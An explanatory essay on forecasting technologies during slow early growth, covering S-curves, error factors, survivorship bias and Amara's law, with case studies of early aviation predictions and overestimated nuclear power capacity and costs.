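# Forecasting Technologies in Their Slow Early Growth: Systematic Errors and What They Suggest About AI

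## Slow early growth and how forecast errors are measured

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost, how widely people will use it and what that use will change. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods into two families. Qualitative methods rely on expert judgment, sometimes collected through structured questionnaires. Quantitative methods use past data, most often by fitting a line or curve to it and extending it into the future.

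A technology is probably hardest to forecast in its slow early phase, when its level is still a small fraction of what it later reaches. Even fast percentage growth adds little in absolute terms then, and forecasters have little data. Aeroplanes, nuclear power stations, mobile phones and solar panels all went through such a phase. People made confident forecasts about each of them during it, and many of those forecasts were far off. According to Amara's law, a popular maxim, people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Whether early forecasts err in a consistent direction depends a good deal on what the forecaster was predicting and how one measures the error.

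### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, as when a technology gains a quarter of a percentage point of its market each year. Exponential growth multiplies the level by the same factor every year, so the yearly gain rises with the level. A technology that doubles its share every two years is growing exponentially, at about 41% a year.

No technology can keep doubling its market share for long, since a share cannot pass 100%. The usual picture of a technology's whole career is therefore an S-curve: a growth path that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Its standard form is the logistic curve, which, as Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, recounts, Pierre-François Verhulst developed in 1838 to describe population growth. The formula is

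$y(t) = \dfrac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$

where $y(t)$ is the level at time $t$, $L$ is the ceiling at which the curve flattens, $k$ is the growth rate in the early years, and $t_0$ is the inflection point, the moment when absolute growth is fastest. On a logistic curve that moment comes halfway to the ceiling. The letter $e$ is the constant 2.718...

The early part of this curve looks like an exponential, and the reason is easiest to see in the equation behind the formula, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, work through:

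$\dfrac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left(1 - \dfrac{y}{L}\right)$

The left side is the speed of growth. Without the bracket, that speed would be proportional to the level, and growth would be exponential. The bracket slows growth, and it equals the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. When $y$ is 1% of $L$, the bracket is 0.99, so the technology grows 1% more slowly than a pure exponential would, a difference too small to see in real data. At a tenth of the ceiling the bracket is 0.9. At half the ceiling it is 0.5, and beyond that point the speed of growth falls, because the bracket shrinks proportionally faster than the level rises.

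*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) points out that the ratio of a technology's current level to the growth it has left, $y/(L-y)$, rises exponentially along the whole curve, which makes the curve easier to work with.

Real technologies follow the logistic curve only roughly. In Wagenvoort's fits to 120 technologies, just over half grew fastest after the halfway mark and the rest before it, though much of that spread may be estimation noise. Tankwa's *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) argues that S-curves are best treated as empirical regularities, not as causal mechanisms or universal laws.

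### One technology, two outcomes

Suppose a technology has 1% of its market, and its share has been doubling every two years. If the doubling continues, its share will be 64% after twelve years. A forecaster sees that the share rose from 0.5% to 1% over the last two years and assumes it will keep gaining 0.25 percentage points a year. That adds 3 points over twelve years, so the forecast is 4%, which is too low by a factor of 16.

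Now suppose growth stops at 2%, perhaps because the technology suits only a niche or a rival gets cheaper. A second forecaster, who had noticed the doubling and predicted 64%, is too high by a factor of 32. The cautious forecaster who predicted 4% is also too high, by a factor of 2. Both forecasters had the same data as before.

The unbroken doubling is a simplification, since growth in a real share would slow somewhat before reaching 64%. The table compares it and the straight line with two logistic curves. Both curves start at 1% in year 0 and have the same early growth rate ($k$ of about 0.35 a year), but one has a ceiling of 100% of the market and the other 10%.

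| Year | Straight line | Doubling every two years | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.27% |
| −2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.53% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 3% | 16% | 13.9% | 6.4% |
| 12 | 4% | 64% | 39% | 8.8% |
| 16 | 5% | impossible (256%) | 72% | 9.7% |

In the four years before the forecast, the two logistic curves are never more than a few hundredths of a percentage point apart, a difference few market surveys could detect. Twelve years later, one technology has 39% of the market and the other has 9%.

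Sandberg and colleagues write that early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point. They also construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until halfway to the ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the first half of such a curve would not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Curve-fitting programs will still estimate a ceiling from early data, and *Forecasting* (2020) warns that the estimate is often too low.

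### Survivorship bias

A technology about to take off can look the same at the time as one about to stall. People later forget the ones that stalled, and studying only the ones that succeeded creates a distortion called survivorship bias.

The choice of cases can easily reverse a conclusion about forecast errors. Suppose ten technologies each have 1% of their market and are doubling every two years. One goes on to reach 64%, and the other nine stop at 2%. A forecaster predicts 4% for all ten. A historian who studies only the winner will find the forecast too low by a factor of 16, while one who studies all ten will find it too high in nine cases. The average outcome is 8.2%, so the forecaster was too high in most cases but too low on average. Whether early forecasts err in one direction can therefore depend on whether one counts cases or averages them.

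Large datasets don't automatically solve this. Wagenvoort began with 1,362 time series covering 339 technologies. Testing the full shape of the S-curve requires nearly complete curves, so he kept only series with at least five data points below 35% of the estimated ceiling and some data above 80% of it. Those filters and a few others left 120 technologies. They excluded high-speed rail and satellite launches, for instance, because their growth showed no visible bend yet. The filters suit their purpose, and a technology that flattened out at a tiny market share could in principle pass them, since the ceiling is estimated from the series itself. The stronger selection probably happened much earlier, when people decided which technologies to collect data on, because few people compile decades of statistics on a product that failed.

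Researchers attach the same condition to their results. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, offer a forecasting method for any technology "that follows an S-curve". The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, writes that innovations emerge from their niches into exponential growth "if successful". A forecaster cannot check either condition when a technology is at the 1% stage.

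### Four things people forecast

Forecasts about a technology can concern at least four different things:

- Feasibility: whether it can work at all.
- Performance or cost: how well it will work, or what a unit of it will cost.
- Adoption: how many people will use it, or how much of it they will install.
- Social effect: what will change because people use it.

A forecaster can be too low on one of these and too high on another, even for the same technology in the same year. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of new technology, gives the example of digital music. MP3 compression made music files much smaller while keeping acceptable sound, so feasibility and performance were settled early. The file-sharing service Napster then showed that people wanted music this way. But there were no licences, no workable way to pay and no legal framework, and for some years the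 main results were lawsuits and falling revenue. Anyone who had inferred from the quality of the compression that the music business would quickly reorganise would have been too early. It would also have been wrong to conclude from the Napster years that digital music was overhyped, since over the next two decades streaming changed how people make, distribute, find and pay for music.

A cost forecast that turns out too high underestimates a technology's progress. Wagenvoort notes that forecasters have often underestimated the adoption of renewable energy and overestimated its cost. Both errors underrate the technology, even though one number is too low and the other too high.

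### The error factor

The error factor is the larger of the forecast and the outcome divided by the smaller, followed by whether the forecast was too low or too high. For example, a forecast of 4% has an error factor of 16, too low, if the outcome is 64%, and a forecast of 64% has an error factor of 32, too high, if the outcome is 2%.

Subtracting the forecast from the actual share can hide a serious error during the slow early phase, when every difference is small, however wrong the forecaster's idea of the growth is. Four years into the example, the straight-line forecast is 2% and the actual share is 4%. The forecast misses by only two percentage points, but it is already off by a factor of 2, and that factor doubles again within about three years.

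Percentage errors have a different problem. A forecast of a positive quantity can be too high by any amount but never more than 100% too low, so averaging percentage errors tends to make over-prediction look like the bigger problem. For example, a forecast of 4% is 94% too low if the outcome is 64%, while a forecast of 64% is 3,100% too high if the outcome is 2%. Ratios avoid this because they treat a forecast of half the outcome and a forecast of double the outcome as errors of the same size.

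Ratios can also be converted into time. If a technology doubles every two years, an error factor of 16 is four doublings, or eight years of growth. Ratios also allow comparisons between forecast errors in different units, such as dollars per genome and gigawatts of solar panels.

An error factor means little without the forecast horizon, because a factor of 2 after one year is a much worse performance than the same factor after twenty. It is undefined when the forecast or the outcome is zero, so it cannot be used for forecasts that something will never happen or for products that never arrive. It also depends heavily on the quantity measured, and Tankwa warns against treating cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable. In the worked example, the straight-line forecast of the level was too low by a factor of 16. But in the last two years of the doubling, the share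 rises from 32% to 64%, or 16 points a year, while the forecaster had expected 0.25 points a year, so the forecast of the annual gain was too low by a factor of 64.

Forecasts of energy technologies can measure either cumulative capacity, the total installed so far, or annual additions, the amount installed in one year. Anyone who expects annual additions to stay level is also forecasting, perhaps without realizing it, that cumulative capacity will grow linearly.

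### Forecasts and scenarios

Some of the best-known numbers about future technology come from scenarios rather than forecasts. Wagenvoort defines a forecast as a prediction that states how likely the various outcomes are, though in ordinary use the word also covers a single best guess. A scenario projects what follows from stated assumptions about factors such as policy, population and economic growth, and is not meant as the most likely future. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios and does not assign likelihoods to them.

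The distinction between scenarios and forecasts affects how errors should be scored. Suppose a scenario assumes that no government will add new subsidies, but several do, and the technology grows faster than the scenario showed. It would be unfair to count this as a straightforward forecasting error, because the scenario's claim was conditional and its condition failed. But ministries and investors plan around such numbers as if they were forecasts, and they bear the consequences of the gap whatever the authors intended. If successive editions err in the same direction, it also becomes reasonable to ask whether the assumptions were ever plausible. A scenario's error factor is therefore worth computing, as long as the projection is still labelled a scenario and someone checks how far its assumptions held.

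### Amara's law as a hypothesis

Roy Amara was an American researcher and for many years president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. Where he first stated his law is uncertain. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Ridley prints a recollection from Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984 and expects that the law first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. According to Saffo, Amara did not name the law himself, was a bit uncomfortable with the name, and thought of the law as a heuristic. In *Amara's law*, Atkins (2001) reposted an email in which Richard Dalton of the Institute used the name and conceded that colleagues disagreed about the exact wording.

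The versions in circulation also differ on timing. In Bill Gates's version, people overestimate the next two years and underestimate the next ten. WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, traces it to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*. Ridley thinks we expect too much in the first ten years and too little in the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen.

Digitopoly attributes both errors to looking at the technology and neglecting the economy around it. In the short run, engineers overlook the friction of procurement, training, compatibility and users' routines. VideaHealth, for example, built software that finds cavities in dental X-rays, but learned only by dealing with dentists that the selling point was a coloured overlay they could show to reluctant patients. In the long run, thousands of firms and users make such discoveries in parallel, and the results build on each other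 in ways nobody could have designed at the start.

Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Suppose an enthusiast looks at the technology with 1% of its market and expects it to gain 2 points a year, eight times its recent pace. If the share doubles every two years, the enthusiast's forecast is too high after four years (9% against 4%), nearly right after eight (17% against 16%) and too low after twelve (25% against 64%). An enthusiast who extrapolates linearly will therefore make the errors Amara's law describes, and people do tend to underestimate exponential growth. A cautious forecaster who extends the recent pace is too low at every horizon. So Amara's law and the claim that early forecasts are generally too low are separate hypotheses, which differ in their predictions about short-horizon forecasts.

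As usually stated, the law is too loose to test. It doesn't specify how long the short run is, and "effect" could mean adoption, social change or both. Almost any early disappointment therefore confirms the first half of the law, and almost any later success confirms the second. A fair test needs forecasts with a date, a horizon and a definite target. For such forecasts, the law predicts mostly over-prediction at short horizons and mostly under-prediction at long ones. The test also needs to include technologies that failed. Ridley's examples include steam locomotives, which many had written off by 1814, and electric motors, which existed by 1885 but did not transform factories until the early twentieth century. Both eventually succeeded on a huge scale. If a technology instead stalls at 2% of its market, optimistic forecasts are still too high after twenty years, and the second half of the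 law is false for that technology.

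## Aviation: forecasts before and after the first powered flight

Wilbur and Orville Wright made the first controlled flights in a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. Aviation's most famous wrong forecasts come from the ten years before that, and most of them were too pessimistic about whether such flight was feasible. Forecasts about what people would do with aeroplanes mostly came later, and some were far too optimistic.

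### What experimenters knew in 1903

Octave Chanute, a retired engineer who built gliders and corresponded with the Wrights, surveyed the field in a paper he read thirteen days after their first powered flight. The figures in Chanute (1904) suggest that engine weight was no longer the main obstacle. The steam engine that Henri Giffard fitted to a balloon in 1852 weighed 154 pounds per horsepower. The steam engine in Clément Ader's 1897 aeroplane weighed about 7 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' petrol engine, at roughly 15 pounds per horsepower, was heavier for its power than Ader's.

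Ader's machine failed anyway, with balance so poor that the French army stopped paying for it. Hiram Maxim, an inventor working in England, built a four-ton machine that could lift its own weight at 36 miles an hour. In 1894 it tore up part of the upper track that held it down, then fell and broke. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, flew steam-driven models for about three-quarters of a mile in 1896, but his full-sized machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903. At the next attempt, on 8 December, it shot upwards, circled and fell into the river, according to *Accidents to the Lebaudy and Langley Flying Machines*. Chanute suspected Langley's launching gear, but thought all three men had failed because their machines lacked stability.

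Most people working on stability flew without engines. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made more than 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896, balancing by shifting his body, until a gust overturned his glider and killed him. Chanute wrote in *Chanute Experiments* that he wanted the wings to adjust themselves, with the operator intervening "only to steer or to alight". The Wrights instead gave the pilot active control, and made thousands of glides before they added a motor.

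In 1903, engines, models and gliders gave good reason to think flight was close, but anyone who looked only at full-sized powered machines saw a run of expensive failures.

### What the sceptics wrote

Lord Kelvin, perhaps the most eminent British physicist of the time, supposedly said in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* repeats the line without a source. In *The Wright Flyer*, a forum thread on Kelvin's supposed sayings, Mr. Miskatonic complains that only a different remark has a source. That remark is genuine, and Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* prints a facsimile of the letter it comes from, dated 8 December 1896, in which Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society. Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning"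 and expected nothing good from the trials he had heard of. He did not call flight impossible, and he gave no argument or date.

George Melville, engineer-in-chief of the US Navy, wrote in 1901 that man was "no nearer fulfillment" of the dream of flight than when he first had it. Melville was referring only to "a commercial solution of the problem", but he also described attempts at flight as on "the verge of the chimerical" (extract in Futility Closet, 2012). The first scheduled aeroplane passenger service began in Florida in 1914.

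Wilbur Wright's pessimism is harder to date. In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, reprinted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he said he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* has "man" and "fifty" instead. He was recalling the remark seven years later and may have embellished it. If the recollection is accurate, one of the best-informed people in the world forecast flight too late by a factor of more than 20. He had just had a disappointing season of gliding, but he evidently wasn't discouraged for long, because that September he lectured to engineers in Chicago on his results. Introducing the lecture, published as Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), Chanute remarked that engineers had until recently "fought shy" of the subject.

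The *New York Times* published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first crash. Its famous estimate rests on an analogy with evolution, in which a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to fly well and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics might therefore develop a working flying machine in "from one million to ten million years", provided someone also overcame the relation between weight and strength in materials. The Wrights flew 69 days later, so even the lower figure was too long by a factor of about five million. But the passage is a joke at Langley's expense and should not be averaged with serious estimates. The paper gave him serious advice in an editorial on 10 December, a week before the Wrights flew, when it urged him to stop wasting his time and money (quoted in Futility Closet's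 *Pie in the Sky*, 2011).

### Newcomb's argument from weight and size

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, gave reasons for his forecast. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in September 1901, he predicted that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect". That was already hard to reconcile with Langley's models, which weighed more than 20 pounds. Newcomb repeated the argument in a magazine essay of 22 October 1903, and a newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, confirms that the essay included the calculation below. He reprinted the essay with changes in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

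Newcomb's calculation starts with a tiny machine that can fly around a room carrying a button. Doubling every dimension multiplies the volume, and so the weight, by eight, but the wing area by only four. If the air supports the same weight per square foot as before, the larger machine can lift only four times the original total weight. Newcomb thought it might carry two or three buttons.

Some made-up numbers show where this leads. Suppose the small machine weighs 1 unit and its wings can support 3, so that the button weighs 2. A machine $n$ times as large in each dimension can then carry a load of

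$3n^2 - n^3$

At twice the original size, the machine can lift 12 units and weighs 8, so it can carry a load of 4 units, or two buttons. At three times the size, it can lift 27 units and weighs 27, so it can barely lift itself. Newcomb doubted that a machine of any size could carry a human being.

The arithmetic is right, but it holds the speed fixed. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the load is really

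$3n^2\left(\dfrac{v}{v_0}\right)^2 - n^3$

where $v_0$ is the small machine's speed and $v$ the large one's. If the machine of triple size flies half as fast again, its wings support about 61 units instead of 27, and it can carry nearly 34. Newcomb knew this. Earlier in the same essay he explained that a wing at a given angle has some speed that "will enable it to bear any required weight". Flying faster does take more power per pound, but engines had been getting lighter for decades.

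Newcomb objected that an aircraft relying on speed to stay up could not land. He had in mind a wing ten feet square, which would need to move at a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints, he asked how the pilot was "ever going to stop". The Wrights used a much bigger wing. Early in 1904, in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Chanute passed on a French rival's figures for their machine: 47.3 square metres of wing, about five times the area Newcomb imagined, 339 kilograms and 12 horsepower. The same letter gives the longest flight as 266 metres in 59 seconds into a wind of 10 metres per second, or about 48 feet per second through the air.

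The Wrights kept a wing that size light enough by building it differently from the way Newcomb had assumed. In 1901 he had asked for a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton. Aluminium comes close to that weight, but a sheet that thin is floppy. The Wrights stretched cloth over a wooden frame and braced two wings against each other with wire, so the stiffness came from the structure.

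Alexander Graham Bell had raised much the same objection, pointing out that a designer can change the model as the machine grows. In the 1906 text Newcomb conceded the point and limited his law to machines of different sizes "on the same model throughout". The limited law no longer rules out a flying machine that carries a man. Newcomb still concluded that the case against long-distance flight was about as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be.

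He also argued that any engine failure would be "necessarily fatal". Lilienthal and Chanute had already shown otherwise, since an aeroplane can glide without engine power, and people had landed gliders thousands of times.

Today in Science History dates Newcomb's sentence about a complete demonstration to his 1906 book, published more than two years after the Wrights flew, although few people yet knew what they had done. It also quotes his 1903 essay as saying that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that would let people fly between continents. In the book this became "not impossible". If both quotations are accurate, Newcomb grew more doubtful after the first flight. By 1911 the aviator Harry Atwood had flown from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opened with a reference to Newcomb's verdict. Arthur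 C. Clarke later made Newcomb a standard example of what Clarke called a failure of nerve.

### The optimists of the same years

Many competent people expected flight to succeed. Fijnje, a distinguished Dutch engineer, reviewed a century of work up to 1892 and concluded that success would come soon. Maxim recalled that when he started, most people did not believe a large machine could ever lift itself by its own power, and he then built one that did. Chanute based his expectation on glides, models, and the fact that the failures had identifiable causes, and his reasons did not depend on the discovery of a new metal or a new force.

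Baden Baden-Powell, the army officer who received Kelvin's letter, published the best forecast of the group a few months later. In an April 1897 article that Pritchard quotes, he argued that aerial navigation would "very probably form a prominent feature in the next great war" and asked what Londoners would say when a hostile airship carrying dynamite hovered over St Paul's. German airships bombed London in 1915.

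Other optimists were too early. Several French aviators predicted that France would surpass the Wrights within three months. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright noted with some satisfaction that two years had passed without this happening. He predicted that an independent solution would take at least five years, but that was too slow, as Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre in France in January 1908.

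### Airlines and air forces

After the first powered flight, some aviation pioneers still doubted that aircraft would transform transport. Chanute thought flying machines would be fast and good for sport, scouting and perhaps some mail, but "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He argued that the square-cube problem would keep them small and that they needed enormous power. Experimental models had lifted only 30 to 55 pounds per horsepower, while a locomotive could haul about 4,000 on level track. He inferred that they could not carry fuel for long journeys, but John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic non-stop in 1919. The Wrights did not expect to revolutionise transport either, and saw the main value of their machine in war and in reaching inaccessible places.

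In a September 1908 article, summarised in The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908), Newcomb now accepted that people could fly but denied that it would matter much. He argued that aeroplanes could not grow large or stop for repairs, so they were useless for commerce, and he thought them useless as weapons too. He had long considered airships more promising, but now calculated that one would have to be half a mile long to compete with ocean steamers. He called the exceptional cases in which an airship might be useful "few and unimportant". Another astronomer, William Pickering, is usually credited with saying that a machine might cross the Atlantic with one or two passengers, but Business Jet Traveler quotes him as adding that "the expense would be prohibitive".

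By the late 1950s more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea, and airlines now carry more than four billion passengers a year. Wright (1908) predicted military use much better than Newcomb did. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he expected each government to spend "many times $200,000" on flying machines within fifteen years. That was correct but modest, since the US Congress voted $640 million for military aviation in 1917 alone.

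Some early promoters foresaw airlines but expected them too soon. In 1843 William Henson and his partners in England promoted an Aerial Transit Company with pictures of its steam-powered aeroplane flying over distant countries. The company never carried a passenger, and airlines began about seventy years later.

### An aeroplane for every family

Enthusiasts made the opposite error about private flying. Between the wars, many expected the aeroplane to go from rich man's toy to household possession, as the car had. In 1933 Eugene Vidal, the US official in charge of civil aviation, proposed a mass-produced two-seater for about $700, close to the price of a car. Manufacturers objected that nobody could build it for that, and the government withdrew the money it had first offered. Vidal's office then held a competition for a safe small aeroplane that almost anyone could fly. The competition produced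 some interesting designs, but the aeroplanes the office bought cost several times $700.

The Second World War revived the idea, since it trained huge numbers of pilots and left factories with spare capacity. American firms built about 35,000 light civil aircraft in 1946, fewer than 16,000 in 1947 and about 3,500 in 1949. A manufacturer who expected the 1946 rate to last would have overestimated 1949 production by a factor of ten. Many buyers found that a small aeroplane was expensive to keep, could not fly in bad weather and landed them miles from their destination. Cheap military surplus aircraft met some of the remaining demand.

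Sales later recovered, but never to the 1946 level. The United States now has roughly 200,000 active general-aviation aircraft, including business jets, for about 130 million households. About ninety years after Vidal's proposal, one aeroplane per family is still too high by a factor of about 650, which runs against the second half of Amara's law.

Airlines avoided most of these problems by spreading the cost of a trained crew and a well-equipped aircraft over many seats, and larger aircraft usually made each seat cheaper. Newcomb had expected nearly the reverse. He wrote in 1901 that even with some revolutionary discovery a flying machine could not "do more than carry its owner".

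### The direction of error

These cases are a biased sample of what people believed, because collectors of quotations look for confident sceptics who turned out to be wrong. In the same 1901 article, Newcomb rightly defended the scientists who had called it absurd to make rain by exploding dynamite over Texas, but hardly anyone quotes that passage. We can therefore be more confident about the direction of each error in the table than about how common it was.

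| What people forecast | Forecasts | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people could fly | Kelvin, Newcomb, Wilbur Wright in 1901 | Too low or too late; Fijnje and Maxim were broadly right |
| How soon rivals would match the Wrights | French aviators: three months; Wilbur Wright: at least five years | Too early; too late |
| Size, load and range | Newcomb, Chanute | Too low |
| Military use | Newcomb in 1908; Baden-Powell in 1897 | Too low; about right |
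| Airline travel | Melville, Chanute, Newcomb, Pickering; Henson in 1843 | Mostly too low; Henson far too early |
| Price of a private aeroplane | Vidal: $700 | Price too low, so progress over-predicted |
| Private ownership | Enthusiasts of the 1930s and 1940s | Much too high |

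## Nuclear power: forecasts that ran far ahead of construction

Official forecasters expected far more nuclear capacity than utilities ever built. Capacity grew quickly at first. In 1955 the world had two power reactors with a combined capacity of 7.4 megawatts, less than a hundredth of one large reactor today. Capacity reached about 7 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) in 1965 and was approaching 92 GW in 1975. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article by Goodman and Krymm published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave these figures and forecast 3,600 GW for 2000. That was about ten times the 351 GW the IAEA counted at the end of that year.

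### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known prediction about nuclear power dates from September 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. The prediction included no number. Critics have treated the phrase as an official promise because the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

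Strauss didn't say which energy source he meant, but the case for fission is much stronger than the case for fusion. An industry association argued in 1980 that he was thinking of fusion, which the AEC was researching in secret at the time of the speech. Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's regulatory successor, reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no sign of fusion in Strauss's papers. Strauss discussed fission in the speech itself. Days later, a radio interviewer asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction. When he spoke publicly about fusion in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

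But Strauss had told his audience that he was speaking for himself, and the electricity industry disowned the remark. One utility president called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The AEC's capacity forecasts are better evidence of what officials expected.

### Forecasts for 1980 and 2000

Goodman and Krymm collected forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The country actually had about 52 GW that year.

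| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 GW | 1.3, too low |
| 1964 | 75 GW | 1.4, too high |
| 1966 | 95 GW | 1.8, too high |
| 1967 | 145 GW | 2.8, too high |
| 1970 | 150 GW | 2.9, too high |
| 1972 | 132 GW | 2.5, too high |
| 1974 | 102 GW | 2.0, too high |

The AEC's 1962 forecast was the most accurate, even though it was made eighteen years ahead. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) puts capacity at 39.8 GW by the end of 1976, so the country reached the forecast level about three years early. Later forecasters had more data and a shorter horizon but did worse, because a boom in reactor orders had begun. According to a review of 1967 in the magazine *Resources*, the high end of each AEC range tended to become the low end of the next.

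Forecasts for 2000 missed by more. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* cites a 1972 AEC forecast that American nuclear capacity would reach 825 to 1,500 GW. Actual capacity was 99 GW in 1994 and about 98 GW in 2000. Even the low end of that range roughly equaled the capacity of all American power stations in 2000.

Officials then cut their forecasts repeatedly. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the agency that inherited the AEC's research lowered the bottom of the range from 850 to 625 GW in 1975. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power* that government expectations had fallen to 340 GW even before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. In 1980 the IAEA projected that nuclear plants worldwide would produce 5,720 to 9,140 terawatt-hours in 2000. It assumed they would run at 65% of capacity,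 which implies about 1,000 to 1,600 GW.

| Forecast for 2000 | Area | Capacity | Error factor, too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | United States | 825–1,500 GW | 8–15 |
| AEC, 1974 | United States | 850–1,400 GW | 9–14 |
| AEC's successor, 1975, low case | United States | 625 GW | 6 |
| US government, before March 1979 | United States | 340 GW | 3.5 |
| AEC, 1974 | World | 2,450–3,950 GW | 7–11 |
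| IAEA, 1975, reference case | World | 3,600 GW | 10 |
| IAEA, 1980 | World | 1,000–1,600 GW | 3–5 |

Goodman and Krymm also published a figure of 5,300 GW, but only as a scenario, a hypothetical maximum for testing uranium supply.

World nuclear capacity had grown by about 29% a year from 1965 to 1975. In their reference case, the forecasters expected growth to slow to about 16% a year from then on, but their capacity forecast was still too high by a factor of 10.

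### Demand, costs and orders

Planners in the industrial countries had come to expect electricity use to grow 7–8% a year for the rest of the century. At 7%, demand doubles about every ten years. Goodman and Krymm knew that the oil crisis of 1973–74 had made this growth less certain, but they expected their 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity to be close to 40% of the world's generating capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total in 2000 was roughly 3,500 GW, of which about 10% was nuclear. Their nuclear forecast was therefore too high by a factor of 10 because it overestimated total capacity by a factor of about 2.6 and nuclear power's share of it by a factor of about 4.

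American officials made the same two errors. Clarence Larson, an AEC commissioner, wrote in 1972 that electricity demand would at least triple in twenty years and that nuclear power would supply about half of it (Larson, in *Atomic Energy in the United States in 1992*). Demand grew by about three-quarters, and nuclear power supplied about a fifth. Larson had warned that he could not be confident demand would keep growing as before, but he still thought a very large nuclear expansion was inevitable.

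Forecasters also expected costs to fall as manufacturers gained experience and built bigger reactors. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed "turnkey" price of $132 per kilowatt, which made it cheaper than a coal plant there. According to one account cited by Montgomery and Quirk, the company's engineers expected to lose money on the first turnkey plant and break even by the third. But General Electric and its rival Westinghouse lost about $1 billion on thirteen plants, and they stopped offering turnkey contracts in the United States in 1966. Utilities had meanwhile taken the turnkey prices as a guide to what reactors cost, and they ordered 52 reactors in 1966 and 1967, mostly without a fixed price.

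The plants ordered in 1965 and 1966 cost about twice the first estimates, and those ordered in the next two years cost two and a half to three times as much. General inflation explains only part of this. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) puts the real increase at 440% between plants started in 1966–67 and those started in 1974–75. It also gives an average rise of 14% a year, which would compound to a little under a threefold increase, so the exact size of the rise is unclear. Either way, costs rose steeply during the years when experience should have been lowering them, as it later did for solar modules.

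Bigger reactors did not deliver the expected savings. Gillespie and colleagues reproduce two regressions by the US Energy Information Administration. With $C$ for real cost per kilowatt, $S$ for reactor size and $T$ for construction time, and everything else held fixed, the regressions amount to

$C \propto S^{-0.569}\,T^{1.210}, \qquad T \propto S^{0.732}$

If construction time stayed the same, doubling the size of a reactor would cut the cost per kilowatt by about a third. But a reactor twice the size took about 66% longer to build. Putting the second relation into the first gives

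$C \propto S^{-0.569 + 1.210 \times 0.732} = S^{0.317}$

so doubling the size raised the cost per kilowatt by about 25%. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true net effect could be zero, but a large saving looks unlikely.

Forecasters also treated orders almost as if they were finished plants. Larson counted contracts for about 130 GW and expected all of it to be running by about 1980, which was 2.5 times the actual capacity. By the end of 1974, American utilities had 232 GW operating, under construction or on order, but they completed less than half of it. An order could be a weak commitment, since 60 of the 134 units in the licensing and construction queue in July 1976 still lacked a construction permit.

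Growth in electricity demand slowed abruptly in 1974, after fuel prices jumped and the economy went into recession. Utilities no longer needed as many new plants of any kind, and many could not finance the ones they had planned. They postponed over a third of the nuclear units under construction that year. In 1975 and 1976 they ordered seven reactors and cancelled sixteen. American utilities placed their last reactor order of that era in 1978, and they completed none of the reactors ordered after 1973.

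### What forecasters could have noticed

A reactor's final cost is known only years after it is ordered. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that utilities had ordered 70 GW by the time the first full-scale commercial plants of the two main designs came into service. Nobody could therefore have checked the early orders against the costs of finished plants.

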